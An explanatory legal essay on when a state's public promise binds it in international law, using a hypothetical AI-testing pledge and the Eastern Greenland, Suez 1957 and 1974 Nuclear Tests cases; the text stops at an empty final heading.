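# When a State's Public Promise Binds It in Law: Unilateral Declarations, Estoppel and AI Safety Pledges

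## How a promise by one state can become law

In international law, a unilateral declaration is a public statement by one state that legally binds that state alone, provided the state intended to be bound. No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in return. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, recognised this in 1974 in two cases about French nuclear tests. In 2006 the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, adopted ten Guiding Principles on such declarations. Most public promises by governments are instead political commitments, which a state means to keep but does not intend to be legally enforceable.

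Whether a state's promise is legally binding matters once its government changes its mind. Suppose a minister announces at an international summit that her country will test every large AI model for dangerous abilities before release and pass the results to other governments. The summit ends without a treaty. Two years later, a new cabinet decides that the tests cost too much and stops them. Other governments protest, and some of their lawyers argue that the country has broken international law. The answer depends on whether the minister's statement was part of a treaty, a binding unilateral declaration, a representation that supports a claim of estoppel, or a political commitment.

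### Four kinds of statement

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The agreement does not have to be called a treaty. Mathias Forteau, who leads the ILC's current work on non-binding agreements, pointed out in a 2024 United Nations report that a "Memorandum of Understanding" may well be one. Suppose the minister and a colleague from a neighbouring state sign a two-page memorandum at the summit. They may have made a treaty if the memorandum requires each state to send the other its test results within thirty days, starting on a fixed date, and provides for an arbitrator to settle any dispute.

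The principle behind treaties is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Under article 26 of the Vienna Convention, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under article 27, a party may not cite its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so the new cabinet could not escape the memorandum by passing a statute.

That principle cannot apply to a unilateral declaration, because there is no agreement. In this version of the story, the minister tells the UN General Assembly that from 1 January her country will not allow the release of any untested model, and that it accepts this as an obligation under international law towards all states. (Lawyers call an obligation owed to the international community as a whole *erga omnes*.) Under the first of the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral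 declarations of States* (2006), a public declaration that shows the will to be bound may create legal obligations. If it does, other states concerned may rely on the declaration and require the country to respect its obligations.

The Commission based the binding force of such a declaration on good faith, roughly the duty of states to deal honestly with one another and to honour the trust that their conduct invites. But the ICJ held in a 1998 judgment between Cameroon and Nigeria that, although good faith governs how states create and perform obligations, it is not itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. A judge therefore cannot treat a broken promise as a breach of law just because the government behaved badly.

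Estoppel stops a state from going back on a clear representation when another state has reasonably relied on that representation to its own detriment. Suppose the minister writes to a small neighbour that it will receive all test results for the next ten years. The neighbour closes its own testing laboratory and dismisses the staff, and then the results stop coming. Its complaint rests more on what it lost by believing the minister than on what she intended. In practice the two grounds overlap, and the ILC conceded in the preamble to its Guiding Principles that it is often difficult to tell whether a legal effect comes from the intent a state expressed or from the expectations it raised in others.

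The remaining case is the political commitment. Suppose the minister and twenty colleagues issue a communiqué in which they write that their governments "intend to work towards" testing before release, and add in the last line that the text creates no rights or obligations under international law. She may be sincere, and her ministry may start hiring testers the next morning, but the governments did not intend to take on a legal duty.

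### Where law ends and politics begins

The Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), a learned society, tried to draw this line in 1983, with Michel Virally as rapporteur. In *International Texts of Legal Import in the Mutual Relations of their Authors* (1983), its members noted a "diversity of opinions" among themselves and printed Virally's conclusions for information, without adopting them. The conclusions therefore carry only Virally's authority, though he had amended them in light of the members' debate. They remain a useful place to start, and Forteau was still citing them four decades later.

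Virally calls a commitment "purely political" when the states that accepted it intended it to bind them only at the political level and to have all its effects there. Because the test is intention rather than strictness, a legal duty can be very loose. A state may owe another only a duty to consult it, to negotiate, or to take some future event into consideration. A third party can still judge, within limits, whether the state performed that duty in good faith, and a breach has the same consequences as a breach of any other legal duty. By the same reasoning, a precise pledge, such as one to test every model above a stated size within sixty days using a named method, stays political if the states that made it intended it to.

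Virally accepted that a single text can contain both sorts of provision. He also described the declaration of intent, which is weaker than a political commitment. In it, a state only indicates its views at the time and does not wish to bind itself for the future. For example, a minister who says that her government currently favours testing has promised nothing. Virally made an exception for statements that had given rise to an estoppel.

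Lawyers still disagree about how far a political commitment has legal effects. Virally thought that a state which has made one remains under the general duty of good faith. If it created the appearance of a legal commitment and another state relied on that appearance, legal obligations could follow, provided the ordinary conditions for creating them were met. That proviso keeps Virally's view compatible with what the ICJ held in 1998. Virally also thought that the state could no longer object that the subject is purely its own domestic affair. On that view, the new cabinet could not tell its critics that AI testing is none of their business. Forteau's 2024 report still listed this among the points to be examined.

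The ILC took up non-legally binding international agreements in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on them in 2026. The draft conclusions define such an agreement as a written agreement between states or international organizations which, "as such", creates no rights, obligations or other binding legal effects under international law. According to Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, a statement by the chair of the drafting committee, the words "as such" leave room for the agreement to have legal relevance in other ways, and some members wanted the commentary to stress that its participants stay subject to the general rules of international law. Oyarzábal (2026), a member who had earlier argued for the benefits of non-binding agreements, conceded in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* that they may have some indirect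 legal effects, which the Commission should address directly and cautiously. The members have not settled what those effects are. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reported particular caution about estoppel and good faith, with the fuller debate due in 2027.

This project covers only agreements. Forteau excluded unilateral acts and "agreements" that an observer might piece together from several states' separate positions. A minister's unilateral political promise therefore has no official definition, but as with agreements, the deciding question is whether the state intended to be legally bound.

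### What follows when a state breaks its word

If a state breaks a legally binding promise, the general law of state responsibility determines the consequences. The International Law Commission set out that law in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation that was in force for it at the time. Under article 12, the origin of the obligation makes no difference, so a state that breaks a binding declaration is in the same position as one that breaks a treaty.

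A state responsible for breaking a binding promise must still perform it. The state must also stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, and give assurances against repetition where circumstances require them. It must make full reparation for any injury by restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying for financially assessable damage that restoration does not cover, and giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology, for whatever remains. If the minister's speech to the General Assembly was binding, her country would have to start testing again. It would owe money only for losses that another state could prove, and proving a loss from a missed AI test might be very hard.

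Several excuses can remove the wrongfulness of a breach, but they are narrow. To plead necessity, for example, a state must show that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. A government that stopped the tests because they were expensive would clearly not meet this standard. A better argument would be that it had withdrawn the declaration before stopping the tests, since the ILC accepts that a state may withdraw a binding declaration if it does not do so arbitrarily.

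An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing one of its own obligations towards the responsible state. This would be unlawful without the earlier breach. Suppose the neighbour has a treaty duty to supply the country with satellite data. Once it has called on the country to resume testing, given notice and offered to negotiate, it may withhold the data, as long as this is proportionate to the injury and serves to bring the country back into compliance. In urgent cases it may act sooner to preserve its rights. It may not use or threaten force, and it must resume the supply once the country has put things right.

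A state that breaks a political commitment incurs no legal responsibility, so the breach cannot justify countermeasures. Forteau saw no disagreement on this point in the United Nations report. The parties to a non-binding agreement can also revoke it at any time, though Forteau wondered whether good faith might rule out an arbitrary revocation.

The disappointed governments can still respond in many ways. In conclusions printed by the Institut de Droit International, Virally allowed the aggrieved party any means within its power that international law does not prohibit. It can protest in public or exclude the country that dropped its pledge from the next round of talks. It can also resort to retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation. If the neighbour had been supplying its satellite data as a favour, under no treaty, it could stop without proving a breach or following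 any procedure. Retorsion can hurt much more than a legal remedy. A country that depends on imported AI chips, which the exporter has no duty to sell, might well prefer an adverse judgment to losing its supply. Other governments will also ask a government known for dropping its pledges to put more in writing next time.

### The Commission and the Court

Neither institution that shaped this law can impose it on an unwilling state. The UN General Assembly set up the International Law Commission in 1947 to help write down existing rules of international law and propose new ones. The Commission does not decide disputes or legislate. States never signed its Guiding Principles or its articles on responsibility as treaties, so the authority of both texts depends on how well they reflect judgments and state practice, and on how courts and governments use them.

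The ICJ decides disputes between states, and its judgments bind the parties to the case. The UN Charter made it the UN's principal judicial organ in 1945, succeeding the Permanent Court of International Justice. Only states can be parties, so a company or a campaign group could not sue there over the abandoned tests. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains, even a state can sue only if every state in the case has consented.

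States consent mainly by agreeing to refer a particular dispute to the Court, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it there, or by making a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The treaty route rarely helps with a unilateral promise, because a promise made outside any treaty has no such clause. A state can therefore owe a duty that no court may rule on, and the new cabinet could clearly breach a binding declaration without ever having to answer for it before a judge. General declarations can also end or expire, and the United Nations list of these declarations marks those of Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador, among others, as having done so.

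## Two early promises: Norway on Greenland in 1919 and Egypt on the Suez Canal in 1957

Before the ICJ stated a general rule in 1974, lawyers who thought a state could bind itself by its word alone had few cases to cite. In *Fifth report on unilateral acts of states*, written for the ILC, Rodríguez Cedeño (2002) wrote that the classic example for many years was an oral answer by Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen. Among later declarations that lawyers consider equally binding, he listed Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal. A court held Norway to Ihlen's answer, but that answer may have been half of an agreement. No court has examined the later declarations, including Egypt's, although Egypt plainly acted alone.

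### What Ihlen told the Danish envoy

In 1919 Denmark had colonies along the west coast of Greenland and a single settlement, Angmagssalik, on the east coast. Norwegians hunted and fished along the rest of the east coast. The Danish government wanted other states to recognise its sovereignty over the whole island, and it had begun with the United States. In 1916, on the day Denmark signed the treaty ceding its West Indian islands, the Americans declared that they would not object if Denmark extended its "political and economic interests" to all of Greenland.

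Denmark's next opportunity came when the Paris Peace Conference set up a committee on Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that Norway wanted. On 14 July 1919 the Danish envoy in Christiania (now Oslo) called on Ihlen. The envoy said that, if the committee asked, Denmark would reply that it had no interests in Spitsbergen and no reason to oppose Norway's wishes there. He added that Denmark meant to raise the question of Greenland with the same committee and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties. Ihlen said his government would examine the question.

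Ihlen gave his answer eight days later and recorded in a one-sentence minute that he had told the envoy Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice judgment that settled the dispute, reproduces the minute. The envoy put it a little more strongly in his report to Copenhagen, writing that Denmark's plans for sovereignty over the whole of Greenland would meet with no difficulties from Norway.

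In January 1921 Denmark asked for written confirmation. Norway refused to give it unless Denmark promised not to interfere with Norwegian hunting and fishing on the east coast. Denmark declined and told its envoy to stop asking and rely on what Ihlen had said. A convention of 1924 gave Norwegians hunting and fishing rights there for twenty years, while each government reserved its position on sovereignty. On 10 July 1931, Norway proclaimed that it had occupied a stretch of the east coast. Denmark was able to bring its case two days later because both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance.

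### Why the answer bound Norway

The Court found for Denmark by twelve votes to two. It held that Ihlen had made a promise about Norway's future conduct. Norway therefore had to refrain from contesting Danish sovereignty over Greenland, and so could not occupy part of the island. The Court did not accept Denmark's argument that Ihlen had recognised an existing Danish sovereignty. He had spoken in the future tense, he knew that Denmark planned to take the matter to the Peace Conference, and Denmark had come back in 1921 to ask for that recognition.

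The judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that a reply was binding when a foreign minister gave it on behalf of his government, in response to a request by another state's diplomatic representative, on a question within his province. The minister's office and the subject established his authority, since telling foreign envoys what the government will do is a large part of a foreign minister's job. The request helped to establish the meaning. A promise to make no difficulties "in the settlement of this question" is very vague on its own, but it is fairly clear when read with the envoy's request, which Ihlen had considered for eight days.

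The Court considered a foreign minister's power to bind the state beyond all dispute, but there was little authority on the question. Anzilotti, one of the two dissenting judges, noted in *Dissenting Opinion of M. Anzilotti* that nobody had shown the Court an earlier decision on it and that scholars had not treated it exhaustively. He reached the same conclusion as the Court from the constant practice of governments. He also thought that Denmark did not need to consider Norway's constitution, because if Norwegian law required Ihlen to obtain someone's consent, Ihlen was responsible for obtaining it before he answered.

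Norway argued that Denmark had never mentioned its plan to extend its trading monopoly to the whole of Greenland and close the coast to outsiders, and that Ihlen would have refused had he known. The Permanent Court of International Justice found it hard to believe that Norway could not have foreseen this. The Americans had understood the same plan from a similar request, and the monopoly dated from the eighteenth century, when Denmark and Norway shared a crown. The judges also declined to read the word "settlement" as a condition that released Norway if no settlement followed. They called the promise "unconditional and definitive" and objected to Norway's later attempt to replace it with one that carried reservations. Ihlen could have asked for protection for the hunters in July 1919, but by 1921 it was too late to make that a condition.

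The Court relied on Norway's other engagements as well as the Ihlen declaration. Norway complied quickly with the judgment. It had made a further claim in 1932, to parts of south-eastern Greenland, and had started a case about them. According to a later order of the Permanent Court of International Justice, Norway revoked that claim two days after the judgment and withdrew the case.

### Whether the answer was unilateral

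If Ihlen gave his answer in exchange for Denmark's support over Spitsbergen, the two governments made an agreement, and the ordinary rule that states must keep their agreements explains the result. The Court found that Danish officials had regarded the Greenland and Spitsbergen questions as linked, and it said that such a link, once Ihlen had answered yes, would have created a bilateral engagement. But it did not decide whether the link had been proved, because it thought Norway was bound either way. A 2005 United Nations report on unilateral acts therefore goes further than the judgment when it describes the Court as having considered the declaration unilateral.

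Anzilotti did not think Norway had given its promise in exchange for Denmark's assurance about Spitsbergen. Denmark had already given that assurance unofficially, and the envoy's instructions treated the subject as an occasion to make an equivalent request, without mentioning a trade. Nothing showed that Ihlen thought he was giving something in return. Anzilotti still called the result an agreement, because Denmark had asked for something and Norway had consented to it. In his view, an agreement between states needs neither a written text nor a concession in return.

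The label affected what each side owed. As Anzilotti read the 1919 agreement, Norway could still press the interests of its hunters in a later settlement. If Denmark had refused to negotiate about them, Norway could have declared itself released from its promise. But Denmark did negotiate, and the 1924 convention gave Norway much of what it wanted, so the promise stood. Anzilotti also held Denmark to the terms of its request. By asking Norway to accept an *extension* of Danish sovereignty, Denmark had admitted that parts of Greenland were not yet Danish. He therefore thought that the 1931 occupation was unlawful, because Norway had promised not to oppose Denmark there, but that it was not void and Norway had to revoke it. The majority held that it was void.

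So even the dissenter thought that Ihlen had bound his country. Cavell, a historian who worked for Canada's foreign ministry, later argued in the journal *Arctic* that newly found documents support Anzilotti's view, although the decision in Denmark's favour may stand on grounds other than history. According to the United Nations report, the British jurist Arnold McNair also saw an informal agreement in the exchange. In 2006 the International Law Commission used the declaration as an example in its commentary, but conceded in a footnote that the declaration's unilateral character is "controversial". The commentary also mixes up the two countries in one place, describing a meeting between Denmark's foreign minister and Norway's ambassador in Copenhagen. Another footnote correctly identifies Ihlen as Norway's foreign minister.

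Reading the exchange as an agreement seems better. An envoy made a request, a minister took a week to consider it, and his answer matched the request almost word for word. The case is good authority that a foreign minister can bind a state orally, but much weaker authority that an unsolicited announcement addressed to nobody in particular can do so.

### What Egypt promised in 1957

On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and the United States protested that this violated international law. At a conference in London, 18 of the 22 states supported an international board for the canal, but Nasser rejected the proposal. British, French and Israeli forces invaded the Canal Zone that autumn, and the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire. By the spring of 1957 Egypt was preparing to reopen the canal but still had no agreement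 with the states that used it.

Egypt's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, prepared a declaration instead. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, he handed the Americans a draft in March and told them that "comments will be welcomed". He was also giving the draft to India, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and three Arab governments.

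The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt* proposed extensive changes to the draft. Other states could have joined the declaration by depositing an instrument of accession with the UN. They would then have been bound by it too, and Egypt could have changed the text only with their agreement. A body representing the canal's users would have had a say over tolls and improvements. These changes would have made the declaration very like a treaty. Egypt did not adopt the accession clause, and it was the only state to take on obligations under the final text, which it issued on 24 April 1957.

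Egypt promised to respect the Constantinople Convention of 1888, the treaty on free passage through the canal, and to maintain "free and uninterrupted navigation for all nations" within the Convention's limits. The March draft had capped toll increases at 1 per cent in twelve months and left larger increases to negotiation, and Egypt kept the cap in April. A shipping company that complained of discrimination would go first to the canal authority. If that failed, the complaint could go to a tribunal of three, with one member named by each side and the third chosen jointly or, if they could not agree, by the President of the ICJ.

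Egypt promised that differences between parties to the 1888 convention about its meaning or application would go to the ICJ. Unlike most states that make unilateral promises, it then accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes under that paragraph of the declaration. Fawzi gave this acceptance on 22 July 1957, on condition of reciprocity.

### Registration and what it proves

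Egypt ended the declaration by stating that the document, "with the obligations therein", was an international instrument and that Egypt would register it with the UN. Fawzi sent the text to the Secretary-General with a letter asking the UN, on his government's behalf, to accept and register it on that basis (*Déclaration*, 1957). The UN did so under Article 102 of its Charter, which requires members to register their treaties and international agreements.

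*Registration of the Egyptian Declaration on the Suez Canal*, a UN note, explains why the UN registered the declaration even though a declaration by one state does not look much like an international agreement. The UN had registered unilateral declarations from the beginning, including those in which new members accepted the Charter and those in which states accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. The conference that drafted the Charter had also taken "agreement" to include unilateral engagements, but only if the state that stood to benefit had accepted them. It is not obvious that anyone had accepted Egypt's. The UN did not look into this, as its practice was to follow the view of the state that submitted the text.

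Registration therefore shows that Egypt thought it was binding itself, since a government that wants to stay free does not normally ask the UN to file its statement among the treaties. Registration does not mean that the UN or anyone else had found the declaration binding, but the state's own view is direct evidence of whether it intended to bind itself.

### How other states reacted

The United States asked the UN Security Council to discuss the canal, and the Council did so at its *776th Meeting* (1957), two days after the declaration. A delegate who had hoped for proposals to discuss complained that Egypt had sent "not a set of proposals but a unilateral declaration", though he accepted that Egypt had taken on certain international obligations in it.

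France was harsher, arguing that a unilateral declaration remains a unilateral act even when registered, so its maker can amend or annul it unilaterally. In the General Assembly's earlier debates on registration, French delegates had wanted "international agreement" to cover even unilateral undertakings. France had identified a real gap, which the American clause on amendments would have closed. But this gap did not necessarily leave Egypt free to ignore the declaration while it stood, and by 2005 Egypt had never modified it.

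The states in the Suez Canal Users' Association, which the canal's main users had formed in 1956, kept sending their ships through under the 1888 convention and avoided the question of whether the declaration was valid. The 2005 United Nations report sets out the opposite conclusions scholars have drawn from this. Vladimir Degan took the episode as proof that a state may find it convenient to assume far-reaching obligations alone, without negotiation, and that such obligations are legally valid. Alfred Rubin noted that if the declaration was an offer of a treaty, the Users' Association had rejected it. He found no consensus that a public statement made with intent to be bound is binding without something more, such as a negotiation, a favourable response or an existing duty underlying it.

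Egypt already owed free passage under the 1888 convention, which complicates Degan's argument. The UN report accepts that one could see the declaration as a way of carrying out that treaty. The cap on tolls and the procedure for complaints are better examples of a purely unilateral promise.

The promise of passage to "all nations" also had a large exception in practice. In May 1957 a spokesman for Nasser announced that no ship under the Israeli flag would pass. The announcement, which appears in COJS's *Suez Canal Crisis* (1957), an online collection of historical documents, was based on Egypt's right of self-defence under the UN Charter and on article 10 of the 1888 convention. Egypt kept Israeli ships out until the peace treaty of 1979. Because it had promised passage only in accordance with the convention, it could argue that the declaration included the convention's exceptions.

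### The two promises compared

Ihlen spoke one sentence in a private meeting and made a note of it, whereas Egypt published a long declaration and deposited it with the UN. The difference in form did not decide whether either promise could bind, but it affected how much a judge would have to infer. In Ihlen's case the judges had to infer his meaning from his office, the envoy's request and the lack of any reservation. They also cited his remark to the envoy in November 1919 that it was a pleasure for Norway to recognise Danish sovereignty over Greenland. Egypt, by contrast, wrote in its declaration that the text contained obligations.

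Ihlen made his promise to Denmark, and only Denmark could complain when Norway broke it. Egypt addressed the whole international community, so a state that had never signed the 1888 convention could also claim the benefit of the cap on tolls. However, Egypt had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction only for disputes about the convention, and a government could not have used that acceptance to sue over a 3 per cent rise in tolls.

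## The Nuclear Tests cases of 1974

The French statements that the International Court of Justice considered in 1974 were much looser than Ihlen's answer or Egypt's declaration. Over four months, French officials discussed the future of their nuclear tests in a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a speech, a television interview and two press conferences. None of these statements mentioned a legal duty. In two nearly identical judgments of 20 December, the Court held that they legally bound France to stop atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The ILC later took much of its Guiding Principles from the Court's reasoning.

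### The dispute

According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in every year but one from 1966 to 1972. It fired most of them at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained that radioactive fallout had reached its territory. France replied that the amount was negligible and endangered nobody. In January 1973 Australia asked France to stop and to give a formal assurance that it would hold no more atmospheric tests in the Pacific. France answered that its tests were lawful. New Zealand sought a similar assurance in talks that April but did not get one.

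Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. The Court's summary of the two judgments, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, shows that the two countries asked for different things. Australia wanted the Court to declare that further atmospheric tests would be inconsistent with international law, and to order France to hold none. New Zealand asked only for a declaration that tests causing fallout violated its rights, without specifying atmospheric tests.

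The applicants relied mainly on the General Act of 1928, a treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, to show that France had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. They also relied on France's general declaration accepting jurisdiction in advance, but that declaration had excluded disputes about national defence since 1966. On 16 May the French ambassador to the Netherlands wrote that the Court was "manifestly not competent". France filed no pleadings and sent nobody to the hearings, and in January 1974 it withdrew from the General Act.

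On 22 June 1973 the Court made an interim order by eight votes to six. Until the final decision, France was to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. The Court made a companion order for New Zealand the same day, by the same vote, as Bishop noted in a digest of the Australian order. France went on testing that July and August, and again from June to September 1974. Australia called this a clear and deliberate breach.

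The Court also decided in June 1973 to deal first with whether it had jurisdiction and whether the claims were admissible. Lawyers for Australia and New Zealand therefore argued those two questions at the hearings in July 1974, not whether the tests were lawful.

### What French officials said

The office of President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing issued a communiqué on 8 June 1974, shortly before that year's tests. It announced that France had reintroduced the security measures around the test zone and would "be in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions" after the summer's series. On its own, this wording describes an ability to test underground and does not rule out further atmospheric tests.

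Two days later the French embassy in Wellington sent a diplomatic note to New Zealand's foreign ministry. In its judgment on New Zealand's claim, the International Court of Justice (1974) quoted the note's statement that the coming atmospheric tests would, "in the normal course of events, be the last of this type". The embassy hoped New Zealand would find this "of some interest" and take it into consideration.

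New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, wrote to Giscard the next day, noting that France had not renounced atmospheric testing without qualification and urging him to do so. Giscard replied on 1 July that he was pleased by Kirk's positive reaction to the announcement "that we are going over to underground tests". The passage that the Court quoted does not include the renunciation Kirk had requested.

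The remaining statements came after the hearings ended on 11 July. At a press conference on 25 July, Giscard discussed a speech in which his prime minister had told the National Assembly that French nuclear testing would continue. Giscard said he had himself made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last", so members of the government knew his intentions. On 16 August the defence minister said on French television that the government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that French technology now made it possible to continue the programme underground, and that France had taken steps to start doing so as early as the following year.

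Finally, on 11 October, the defence minister twice told a press conference that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 and that France was ready to test underground. When a questioner pointed out that he had left out the embassy's qualification, he agreed that he had. He added that other governments could learn of the decision from the press and presidential communiqués, whether or not France had officially told them.

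Giscard's remark of 25 July is the only unqualified statement that the 1974 series would be the last, and he made it while explaining what his ministers had known. The August statement is about the government's efforts, the September one is about technical possibilities and plans, and the October one covers only one year.

### How the proviso fell away

New Zealand regarded "in the normal course of events" as an escape clause. Its counsel told the judges in July that France was offering, at most, to stop disregarding an existing court order when it chose, and that even this offer was qualified. Australia's Attorney-General, Lionel Murphy, told them that the communiqué was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking".

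The later statements did not change either government's mind. After the foreign minister's speech at the UN, Murphy told the Australian Senate that "in legal terms, Australia has nothing from the French Government which protects it". On 1 November Kirk's successor, Wallace Rowling, said that France had left open the option of further atmospheric tests.

The Court disagreed. It took Giscard's remark of 25 July and the defence minister's of 11 October to show that France's official statements were not subject to "whatever proviso, if any", the phrase had implied. This is partly reasonable, since a president has more authority than an embassy, and the minister could easily have repeated the qualification when his questioner reminded him of it. But he agreed only that he had left the words out, and did not say that they no longer applied. The Court inferred that the proviso had ended from its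 omission in a statement that was only about 1975.

### The Court's test

The Court stated the law in paragraphs 43 to 46 of the Australian judgment. It said it was "well recognized" that a state's unilateral declaration may create legal obligations, but cited no earlier case, not even the one about the Ihlen declaration. A declaration becomes a legal undertaking when the state intends to be bound by its terms. If the state gives the undertaking publicly and with that intention, it is binding, even outside international negotiations. The Court did not say that a private promise can never bind.

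The Court also held that other states need not give anything in exchange for a declaration, accept it or even react to it for it to be binding. It reasoned that requiring any of these would be inconsistent with the strictly unilateral nature of the act. This is a little circular, since Anzilotti and others had doubted that a strictly unilateral promise was what bound a state. The judgments also went furthest beyond the Ihlen case on this point, since that case had involved a request and perhaps a bargain.

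Under paragraph 44, not every unilateral act implies an obligation, so a judge must interpret the act to determine whether the state intended one. The judge must also interpret restrictively any statement that would limit the state's freedom of action, which means reading a doubtful promise so that it limits that freedom as little as the words allow.

International law imposes no strict requirements on the form of a unilateral declaration, and it makes no essential difference whether a state speaks or writes. The Court quoted its 1961 judgment in the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, under which parties may choose any form they please, provided that it clearly shows their intention. A statement at a press conference can therefore be as binding as a signed instrument.

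The Court held that the binding force of such declarations, like that of treaties, rests on good faith. States must be able to trust one another to cooperate, so they may require a State to keep a declaration it has made.

In paragraphs 47 to 51 the Court applied these rules to France. It had to form its own view of what France meant. Australia's belief that it had received no binding undertaking could not bind the Court, because Australia was "in no way a party to the text".

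The speaker's office mattered because the president's public statements as head of state are acts of the French State in international relations. The Court treated Giscard's statements and those of ministers acting under his authority as a whole. This was important to the judgment because no single statement then had to meet every part of the test. The judges could rely on the July statements for the clearest wording, the September speech at the UN for the widest audience, and the October statements for the absence of a proviso.

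The Court also considered the circumstances. French officials had spoken publicly and *erga omnes* about the tests that Australia and New Zealand were challenging in court. France "was bound to assume that other States might take note" of the statements and rely on them. The Court concluded that Giscard had given an undertaking to the international community as a whole. France had always denied that any rule required it to stop testing, but this did not change the legal effect of its statements, because a state can bind itself to give up something it was previously free to do.

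The Court held that France had not given its undertaking in "implicit reliance on an arbitrary power of reconsideration", so France could not withdraw it at will. The word "arbitrary" suggests that a state might withdraw a promise for a sufficient reason, but the judges gave no example of such a reason. They added that the precise nature and limits of the obligation depended on the terms France had publicly used.

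This part of the judgment shows little sign of the restrictive interpretation. A judge who read the French statements so as to limit France as little as possible would probably have kept the embassy's proviso and taken the reference to 1975 to cover only that year. Although the Court warned against reading too much into a state's words, it read France's words generously when deciding whether France had made a permanent promise at all.

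### Why the Court never ruled on the tests

Finding that France had promised to stop testing did not automatically settle the claim that its tests were illegal. The Court connected the two by asking what the applicants really wanted. It asked this before considering its jurisdiction over the case, relying on what it called an "inherent jurisdiction", which any judicial body has, to check that a genuine dispute still exists.

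The judges found that both countries' original and ultimate objective had been to end the atmospheric tests, and that a declaration of illegality would only have been a means to that end. They took Murphy's protest that France had given no firm assurance to imply that a firm assurance would have been enough. Rowling had said that the dispute would persist until New Zealand had an assurance that "nuclear testing of this kind" was finished for good. The Court concluded from this and similar remarks that New Zealand's claim, despite its wider wording, concerned only atmospheric tests that sent fallout onto New Zealand's territory.

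France was now legally obliged to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, so the applicants had obtained what they wanted and the dispute had disappeared. A claim for damages might have kept Australia's case going, but Australia had not made one. In each case, the Court found by nine votes to six that the claim "no longer has any object" and did not need to be decided. It did not rule on whether atmospheric testing was lawful, and the interim measures lapsed.

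This approach suits Australia's application better than New Zealand's. Australia had asked for an order to stop the tests, and a binding promise is a fair substitute for one. New Zealand had asked the Court to declare that its rights had been violated, and a French promise about future tests could not satisfy that request.

### The objections of the dissenting judges

The Court decided the case on a point that nobody had argued. It acknowledged that it could have reopened the hearings to let the parties comment on the later statements, but thought this unnecessary. It reasoned that the applicants had raised the subject in July, that both had since commented in public, and that the new statements merely supplemented the old ones. This reasoning is not convincing, because the Court relied on two of those later statements to get rid of the proviso. France was not heard either, by its own choice,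 although the judgment depended on what it intended. The judges expressed regret about France's absence.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Garfield Barwick* objected that the Court had heard argument on only two questions, jurisdiction and admissibility, and had based its judgment on neither. Barwick was Australia's chief justice, and Australia had chosen him to sit as a judge in the case.

Judges Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga and Waldock wrote a joint dissent. In *Word Made Law*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, Franck (1975) found their case strong and "even rather persuasive". In his summary, the dissenters argued that the General Act gave the Court jurisdiction and that the applicants had raised legal questions they were entitled to have answered. They also argued that the Court should consider whether the French statements had ended the dispute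 together with the merits, after both sides had been able to present evidence and argument. In their view, the Court could not dispose of that question without first deciding that it had jurisdiction.

According to Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, the four judges who wrote the joint dissent declined to take a position on whether a state can bind itself by a public statement, because nobody had argued the question before them.

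Judge de Castro (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, thought the majority was right to consider France's statements, which he described as clear, formal and repeated, and he accepted that France seriously intended to stop the tests. But he distinguished between announcing a programme, making a promise that binds only morally, and making one that binds in law. The last requires a clear sign that the state wants to be bound, which a court may not presume. He saw no indication that France had meant to give up atmospheric tests even if its national defence should one day require them again. If France had created an obligation with the force of a treaty, he asked, did it owe that obligation to "the whole world?"

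De Castro inferred from France's attitude that it regarded its statements as political and their subject as a matter of national defence within its own jurisdiction. In today's terms, he thought France had made a political commitment. He also noted that the law generally requires something in return for a promise and lets its maker withdraw it until the other side accepts. He understood why his colleagues did not want to prolong a case that had probably become pointless. But he thought a court must consider possibilities as well as probabilities, and it was still possible that France would change its mind.

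De Castro seems to have the stronger argument about France's actual intention. The evidence shows that the government had decided to move its tests underground and was happy for everyone to know it, but not that anyone in Paris thought about legal obligation. The majority's result is easier to defend if "intention" means what other states could reasonably infer from a government's words, rather than what its officials had in mind.

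### Franck on reliance and Rubin on precedent

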